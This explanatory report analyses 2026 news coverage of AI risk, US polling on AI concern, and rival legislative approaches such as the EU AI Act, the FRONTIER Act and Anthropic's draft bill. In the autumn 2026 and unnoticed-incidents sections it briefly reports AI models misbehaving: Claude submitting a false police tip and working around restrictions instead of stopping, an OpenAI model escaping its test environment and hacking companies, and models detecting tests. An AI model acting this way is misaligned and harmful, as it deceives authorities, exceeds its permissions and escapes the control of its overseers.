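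Studies of older coverage found more optimism. For *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026), three graduate students coded 208 articles published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022, before ChatGPT. Benefits were the main focus of 46% of the articles, and drawbacks of 37%. The most common complaint, in 53%, was that AI didn't work well enough. Only five articles mentioned fear of mass job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence.

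By 2023 the tone of coverage had become more critical in at least some places. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers from June 2020 to September 2023. The study found the reporting more nuanced and critical than people had assumed, despite some fascination with ChatGPT.

### Whom journalists quote

People in the industry have dominated AI news for years. Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, which describes research from 2018, reports that a third of British articles about AI relied on industry sources, nearly twice as many as relied on academics. One article in eight mentioned Elon Musk.

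Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, found an even stronger pattern in the *New York Times*, where 67% of the people quoted on AI from January to March 2024 worked for commercial technology companies. The newspaper also tended to present critics from universities and civil society as sceptics, and called one Berkeley professor an "outside expert". Barakat works for a firm that campaigns on the politics of technology and does not give the number of articles, so the exact figure deserves some caution. But Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025), in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, also found business voices prominent in Swiss, German, British and American newspapers between late 2020 and late 2022. Scientists were prominent too, while ethical questions got relatively little space.

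Articles are much more favourable when the only people quoted have a stake in the product. Vicsek and colleagues divided their 208 articles by source:

| People quoted | Articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake, and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The quotations alone do not explain this. An article's subject influences both its tone and the reporter's choice of source, such as the company for a product launch or a lawyer for a wrongful arrest. Journalists can also disagree with the people they quote. In the *New York Times*, 38% of the articles that quoted only people with a stake still emphasised costs, compared with 7% in the *Wall Street Journal*.

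Activists appeared in only eight of the 208 articles, and seven of those articles were mainly about costs. Most of these studies attribute positive coverage partly to industry sources. That was reasonable for 2018 or 2021, but it has been less reasonable since 2023, when executives and researchers from the largest AI companies began warning about extinction. A newspaper that quotes mostly industry sources may now print more about catastrophe than one that quotes mostly academics, who more often worry about misuse and misinformation.

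### Did attention last after 2023?

The extinction statement of May 2023 had famous signatories and was almost ideal for a news story. According to CJR's *Q&A* (2023), it was only 22 words because the signatories didn't necessarily agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it. Readers therefore saw agreement, although a longer text would have revealed a dispute.

News coverage doesn't seem to have led many people to look for more information. In the search data from Trippenbach and colleagues, interest in AI regulation rose only with the August 2025 reports of suicides among young chatbot users. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed low even after the November 2023 international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain.

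These search data can mislead because Google usually shows searches as a share of their highest point on the chart. If searches for a phrase rise from 1,000 a week to 4,000 in 2023 and then to 100,000 in 2025, the first increase goes from 1 to 4 on a scale of 100 and is barely visible. People may also have searched for other words, such as the name of someone who signed. The data are good evidence that the suicides drew far more interest in regulation than the statement did, but weaker evidence that the statement drew none.

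News coverage lasted longer than search interest. In Shen's data, AI-risk articles made up a larger share of the *Wall Street Journal* in 2025 than in any year before the statement. Shen attributed peaks in the coverage related to misinformation mainly to political events, including the European Union's AI Act, American executive orders and companies' voluntary safety commitments. Government action on a risk gives journalists a new reason to write about it, which a repeated warning rarely does.

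Pew's measure of concern about AI jumped between 2022 and 2023, when coverage surged, but has stayed level since, which suggests that more coverage isn't enough by itself to raise concern. Early news about an unfamiliar technology may affect people much more than later news, or people may have reacted in 2023 to ChatGPT itself rather than to anything they read. In experiments, headlines can slightly change people's views of AI, but these results can't explain why national opinion moved in one year and not the next.

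### Autumn 2026

The alarming news of autumn 2026 was about things AI systems had already done as well as what they might do. This is the order of events in the United States:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 19–23 | 55% tell Quinnipiac University Poll that AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives |
| July | Anthropic's model Claude submits a false tip to a Philadelphia police website |
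| September | Several polls follow public warnings about AI agents acting outside human control |
| By October 8 | Leaders of AI companies are calling for a slowdown, and President Trump is opposing one |
| October 9 | Anthropic reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites |
| October 10–12 | At most about 2% of voters name AI as the country's most important problem |
| November | Midterm elections |

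Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted the tip to a police website that collects information about unsolved murders, where it was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the submission "unacceptable". Anthropic's report of October 9 covered other cases from its tests and internal use, some on US government agency websites. In most of these cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

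The press reported the false tip in October, so that coverage can't explain the high levels of concern that pollsters found in September. Those polls could reflect the earlier warnings about agents, but only if concern had risen since the spring.

The share of people who told Quinnipiac they expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in March 2026 and 53% in September. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If September's was similar, the margin on the difference is about 4.7 points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 3. The share had risen earlier, from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Over that period, the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, so many of the new pessimists may previously have had no opinion.

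Opposition to an AI data centre in the respondent's own community did rise, from 65% in March to 72% in September, which is more than the margin of error. Opinions could evidently shift in those six months, but this question was about local data centres, which candidates were arguing about. The question about daily life may also be a poor measure of the fear that rogue agents would cause.

In September, Quinnipiac found that 73% were concerned about AI threatening human survival, but there is no earlier reading to compare this with. In March, 80% had already said they were concerned about AI in general, including 38% who were very concerned. Fear of a catastrophe may have grown over the summer, as YouGov's September poll suggests, but a high figure after alarming news does not by itself show an increase.

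The news also affects when pollsters ask about survival and human control. They asked after the warnings, when the answers would interest editors, and rarely in quieter months. The results then become news. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) is an Associated Press story about its own poll. It describes the fear of AI escaping human control as "once the stuff of science fiction". A truck driver the reporters interviewed brought up the 1984 film *The Terminator* and said that people relate to it.

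Even a clear rise in concern in September would not show that the warnings caused it, because company leaders' calls for a slowdown, the president's response and an election campaign about data centres all reached the public within a few weeks. A better test would compare people interviewed just before a story broke with those interviewed just after, since economic conditions and the campaign would be nearly the same for both groups. Gallup could make this comparison with its survey of Americans from October 1 to 19, because Anthropic's report came out during that period.

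### Why do some incidents go unnoticed?

In probably the most alarming incident of the summer, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other companies. Most people in Engagious's August focus groups had not heard of it. A few focus groups can't measure national awareness, but they suggest that some people are calm about AI because they haven't heard the news, not because they dismissed it.

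An ordinary AI incident gets little coverage. For their six-country study, Allaham and colleagues also used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and retrieved 2,724 articles about 529 incidents between 2017 and mid-2023. That is about five articles per incident, and the typical number is probably lower, because a few famous cases would raise the average.

The suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots attracted much more interest than a model's escape from its test environment. Each suicide involved a named teenager, a family and a lawsuit, and any parent could imagine the situation. Readers have to know what a test environment is and why the model should have stayed there before the escape can frighten them. The victims of the escape were companies, and no one was hurt. Such a story also has to compete with coverage of a war and an election.

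The false tip is easier to picture, since everyone knows what it means to lie to the police about a murder. It also resembles the small accidents that Kasperson and colleagues expected to cause alarm, because it suggests that a company didn't know what its own system was doing. But the same theory could explain indifference equally well, since the tip did little damage and the spam label could suggest that ordinary precautions had worked. Kasperson and colleagues admitted in 1988 that they didn't know whether a full theory could predict public reactions. To test the theory on AI, researchers would have to rate incidents for drama, familiarity and identifiable victims before counting the articles about them.

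Some incidents go unreported simply because nobody outside the company knows about them. A plane crash has witnesses, and a government agency investigates it. When an AI model misbehaves in a company's own tests, the evidence is usually in the company's records, and the company may overlook it, as Anthropic did for weeks with the false tip. The public therefore usually learns of such an incident only if the developer finds and discloses it. Developers that look hardest for these incidents and publish what they find may get the worst headlines, while a company that never checks appears to have a clean record.

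## How do lawmakers act on a risk that can be neither proved nor ruled out?

Lawmakers decide who bears the burden of proof. A law can keep an AI model off the market until its developer shows that it is safe enough, or it can let the developer sell the model until the government shows that it is dangerous. By early December 2026, the European Union had put part of this burden on developers, while the US Congress was still debating several bills and had passed none.

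### Who has to prove what

Most products are legal to sell by default. Anyone may sell a new kind of chair, and the state steps in only if the chairs turn out to be unsafe. A new medicine is illegal to sell until its maker produces evidence for it. These two systems lead to different decisions only when the evidence is mixed.

Suppose half the specialists who examine a model think it could help someone make a dangerous virus, and half think it couldn't. Neither the developer nor the government will be able to prove its case. The model therefore stays off the market if the developer must show that it is safe, and goes on sale if the government must show that it is dangerous. Expert estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe differ by a factor of more than 100, so many cases could depend solely on who has the burden of proof.

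A law also has to set how strong the proof must be. Requiring a formal guarantee would ban every chatbot, because nobody can provide such a guarantee. In September 2026, American senators were considering a much weaker requirement, a "duty of care" under which companies would have to demonstrate that they were taking reasonable precautions (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). A developer could meet such a duty by showing how carefully it had worked, much as the makers of aircraft software do.

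### Precaution has risks too

According to the precautionary principle, lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off protection against serious harm. Governments adopted a well-known version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, but it applies only to environmental harm and cost-effective measures, and it doesn't specify how much protection to provide. Stronger versions put the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the risky activity.

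The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear* that strong versions of the precautionary principle give no guidance, because precautions create risks of their own. A country that refuses nuclear power may burn more coal, which has killed far more people. A rule against anything that might cause serious harm would therefore forbid both building a nuclear reactor and not building it. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice only the danger they already have in mind. Delaying AI by a year might prevent a disaster, but it might also delay a cancer drug.

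The usual reply is that irreversible harm is a special case. A government can drop a rule that needlessly delays a safe model, but it can't correct the mistake of permitting one that ends civilisation. Economists have argued since the 1970s that it is worth giving something up to keep options open while waiting for more information. Sunstein largely accepts this, and has proposed extra precautions against irreversible and catastrophic harms as long as regulators still weigh the costs. But delay can also cause irreversible harm, as when a patient dies before the cancer drug arrives, so lawmakers still need some idea of how large and how likely each harm is.

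### When the better policy flips

Suppose a government is thinking of making AI companies test their new models for an extra year. The delay would cost $200 billion in lost benefits. A catastrophe would do $100 trillion of damage, a little less than the world economy produces in a year, and the extra tests would prevent one catastrophe in ten. If *p* is the probability of a catastrophe without the tests, the average saving is

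*p* × 1/10 × $100 trillion = *p* × $10 trillion

The tests are worth $200 billion only if *p* is above 2%. Here is the result for some of the experts' estimates. They refer to slightly different disasters and periods, but they give a realistic range:

| Source of the estimate | *p* | Average saving | Require the tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate | 0.12% | $12 billion | No |
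| Expert panel, by 2050, if AI improves slowly | 1% | $100 billion | No |
| Expert panel, by 2050, if AI improves rapidly | 5% | $500 billion | Yes |
| Concerned experts in the same debate | 20% | $2 trillion | Yes |

Even if all these people agreed on the harm from delay, the harm from a catastrophe and the value of testing, they would still disagree about the law. The panel's median answers favor the tests in one scenario and count against them in the other.

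Doubts about testing can matter as much as doubts about the danger. If models can often detect when they are being tested, and the extra year prevents only one catastrophe in 100, the probability of catastrophe needed to justify the delay rises from 2% to 20%.

The size of the loss depends partly on whether the damage can be undone. If the government could recall a dangerous model and undo 99% of the damage, the loss would fall to $1 trillion. Even if the catastrophe were certain, the tests would then save only $100 billion, which is less than they cost. Someone who also counts future generations might put the loss from extinction at 100 times $100 trillion. The break-even probability would then be 0.02%, and even the sceptics should want the tests. But a large enough loss can justify almost any precaution. Sunstein's objection then applies again, since AI might also prevent an extinction,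 for example by helping to stop a pandemic.

### From an outright ban to a court order

The main laws and proposals differ most in what it would take to stop a model:

| Measure | Status | What it takes to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Proposed in the US | The model counts as superintelligent, or a new regulator has no rules yet |
| EU AI Act | In force | The European Commission has serious and well-founded concerns |
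| FRONTIER Act | Proposed in the US | The commerce secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Circulated in Congress | The Commerce Department persuades a federal court of such a risk |

The strictest proposal is *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from the independent senator Bernie Sanders and the Democratic congressman Greg Casar. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI, regardless of any evidence that a system is safe, with up to 20 years in prison for people who break the ban. It would also pause other advanced AI until a new federal agency had rules and a way to review models. The bill defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Read literally, this may already cover some models on sale.

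The EU's AI Act lets developers release a model without prior approval, but it presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a "systemic risk". A developer who disagrees has to make the case. Developers of these models must test them, including with simulated attacks, and must reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. Under Article 93, whose powers took effect in August 2026, the Commission can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but it needs evidence first.

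The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would write something close to the expected-cost calculation into law. Safety measures would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier to report on them at least every six months. But the bill doesn't specify which probability the verifier should use. A developer would prefer a verifier who put it at 0.12% to one who put it at 20%, though the government would have to approve each verifier's methods and could take away its licence.

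A bad report wouldn't take a model off the market. The bill's section on verifiers sets fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, give it access or report on time, but none for a poor assessment. To stop a model, the commerce secretary would have to find an imminent risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The secretary could issue a provisional order for up to 45 days before completing the full finding. Later orders would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding. In September the bill was still in a House committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page.

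Anthropic's draft bill would make it harder to stop a model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the confidential text, which Politico published on 16 October. The draft uses the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, but the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block a model, and no other agency could suspend one. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that the court would not have to defer to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model on sale.

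The word "imminent" may be a bigger obstacle than the court. The department could probably show that a cyberattack already under way was imminent. It would struggle to show this for a model with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe in the next few decades, although in the example above a 5% chance is more than enough to justify action. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders have the same weakness, but that bill also gives officials continuing oversight of the evaluators. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would not need a licence. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price.

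Anthropic defended the draft as a set of "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). After the criticism, it promised to rewrite the part that would override state laws. Hashim is very critical of the draft but thinks it improves on the FRONTIER Act in its rules on company security and on models that escape containment.

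### The models that the government did stop

Anthropic had a reason to want a judge involved, because on 12 June 2026 the US government ordered it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, that it had released three days earlier. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, writes that officials had reportedly found ways round the models' safeguards, and that the order forced a shutdown of the systems.

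The restrictions lasted 18 days. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted them on 30 June after reviewing its national security concerns. Access began to return the next day, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Zafar (2026) writes in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the department never told Anthropic why it had imposed the controls.

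The government used existing export-control powers, so it did not have to prove anything to a court first. If officials had found a serious weakness, the precaution of stopping access first and checking afterwards worked as intended. If they hadn't, the company and its customers lost almost three weeks for nothing. Without a published explanation, outsiders can't tell which it was. The FRONTIER Act seems a better compromise than the directive or Anthropic's draft, because officials could still act within hours but would have to put their reasons in writing.

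The June order came two days after the Forecasting Research Institute finished surveying its expert panel on when a major government would restrict an AI release on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would do so by 2030. The order didn't count because the models were already public. Some forecasters who expected a long wait had argued that governments usually regulate how people use a product, not its release, which fairly describes the June order.

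Federal oversight was otherwise mostly voluntary. Mollenkamp reports that President Trump had recently signed an executive order under which federal agencies would review new frontier models (the most advanced ones) if developers agreed.

### What officials and lawmakers believe

*Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a survey in which dozens of current and former American officials gave at least a 10% chance that humans will lose control of AI. Nearly half of the respondents had served in the Defense Department. Officials who worry about AI are probably more likely to answer such a survey, so we can't infer from it how common this view is in government.

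For Congress, the best evidence is a count of public statements. *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026) finds that 42 of the 100 senators in the next Congress have made statements that take catastrophic AI risk seriously, as have 120 of the 435 members of the House. Claude did the first grading. Amram then checked nearly all the senators but fewer of the House members, so the House figure is less reliable. Both counts also miss politicians who worry only in private, and include any who speak gravely about the risk but vote against every bill to address it.

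Congressional staff don't expect voters to reward action on AI. Only 6% of senior staff in the Punchbowl News survey expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues, compared with 93% for inflation and the cost of living. The share was similar among Democratic (7%) and Republican (5%) staff. This was a prediction about voters, and staff who made it may themselves have been very worried about AI.

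The prediction was a good one, since AI came near the bottom of most rankings of issues. But a 2019 study by Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes found that senior congressional staff often badly misjudged their constituents' opinions on policy, and that staff with more contact with business groups tended to misjudge them more. If the same is true of AI, staff may correctly believe that few people base their vote on it without realising how many want regulation.

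### What the public asks for

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 30% said companies should stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% said they should slow down. CBS News also found that Americans would rather slow AI development than stop it.

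The public wanted more AI regulation before the autumn's alarming news. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 adults in February and March, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% said too much, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*. Even among Republicans, 53% said too little. By October, most voters thought neither the Trump administration nor Congress was taking the risks seriously enough, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).

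The 86% probably overstates how firmly people hold this view. "Independent safety standards" sound harmless, and slower development may not seem like much of a sacrifice to someone who already thinks AI is moving too fast. A question that mentioned higher prices or a Chinese lead would be a harder test. Still, support would have to fall by at least 36 points to lose its majority.

### Why Congress has not acted

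Low salience is the simplest explanation. A senator who votes against safety standards may disappoint 86% of voters but lose hardly any of their votes, because they choose candidates on other grounds. Voters can't easily punish a party for its position either. Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026) report in *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* that 51% of Americans said in July that they agreed with neither party on AI policy.

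Attention in Congress rose sharply in September, but no law followed. A researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. One House Democrat responded that Congress should "act with urgency" (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that sources saw a Senate bill from the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune as the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Cruz said the two parties didn't yet agree on the text (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

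Competition with China is the most common argument against a pause. If American companies stop and Chinese companies don't, the United States suffers the disadvantages of the delay and may face the same danger anyway. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said he would be open to a pause only if it were verifiable and included China. This is a serious objection to a long pause by one country but a poor one to audits and incident reports, which need not delay a model by much. Sanders and Casar try to answer the objection by directing the government to seek international agreements and use export controls.

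Industry money is harder to assess. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reports that Leading the Future, a political committee that favours lighter regulation, planned to spend $125 million on the 2026 elections, more than six times what Anthropic gave to an opposing group. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican congressman, told followers on X that he doesn't think Congress "will ever bite the hand that feeds it". Lobbying may matter more than donations. Newsquawk (2026) relayed a report in October that the three senators had been close to proposing their bill when disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold.

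The companies don't all want the same thing, however. Anthropic supported an AI safety bill in Massachusetts and OpenAI objected to it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Low public attention and lobbying also reinforce each other. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper has argued that business gets its way most easily on issues that voters ignore, because few people are watching when lawmakers settle the details.

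Some lawmakers may doubt the danger. Most members of Congress have made no statement that Amram counts as taking it seriously, and experts' estimates vary so widely that a sceptical senator can cite respected experts. Doubt is a good reason to oppose the ban on superintelligence, but a weaker reason to oppose independent testing, which would help show whether the doubt was justified.

The legislatures of California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, and Illinois went furthest by requiring independent audits, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. State lawmakers heard the same experts disagree and faced many of the same lobbyists, and their voters didn't rank AI highly either, so these conditions don't make modest regulation impossible. Competition with China may better explain the difference between the states and Congress, because state politicians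 can leave foreign rivals to Washington.

Congress, unlike the states, must also decide what to do about state laws. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would override many of them, and so would the Senate proposal, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Companies want a single national rule, while many safety advocates fear losing strong state laws in exchange for a weak federal one. Some conservatives object on grounds of states' rights. Chip Roy, a Republican congressman, called overriding state laws a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Lawmakers who believe in the danger and want regulation can therefore still vote against a bill because it overrides state laws.

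Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and members of both parties are forming a House caucus on AI safety. But under the Senate's current rules, most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Even if all 42 senators on Amram's list supported the same bill, it would need 18 more votes, and then the signature of a president who in October opposed a slowdown.
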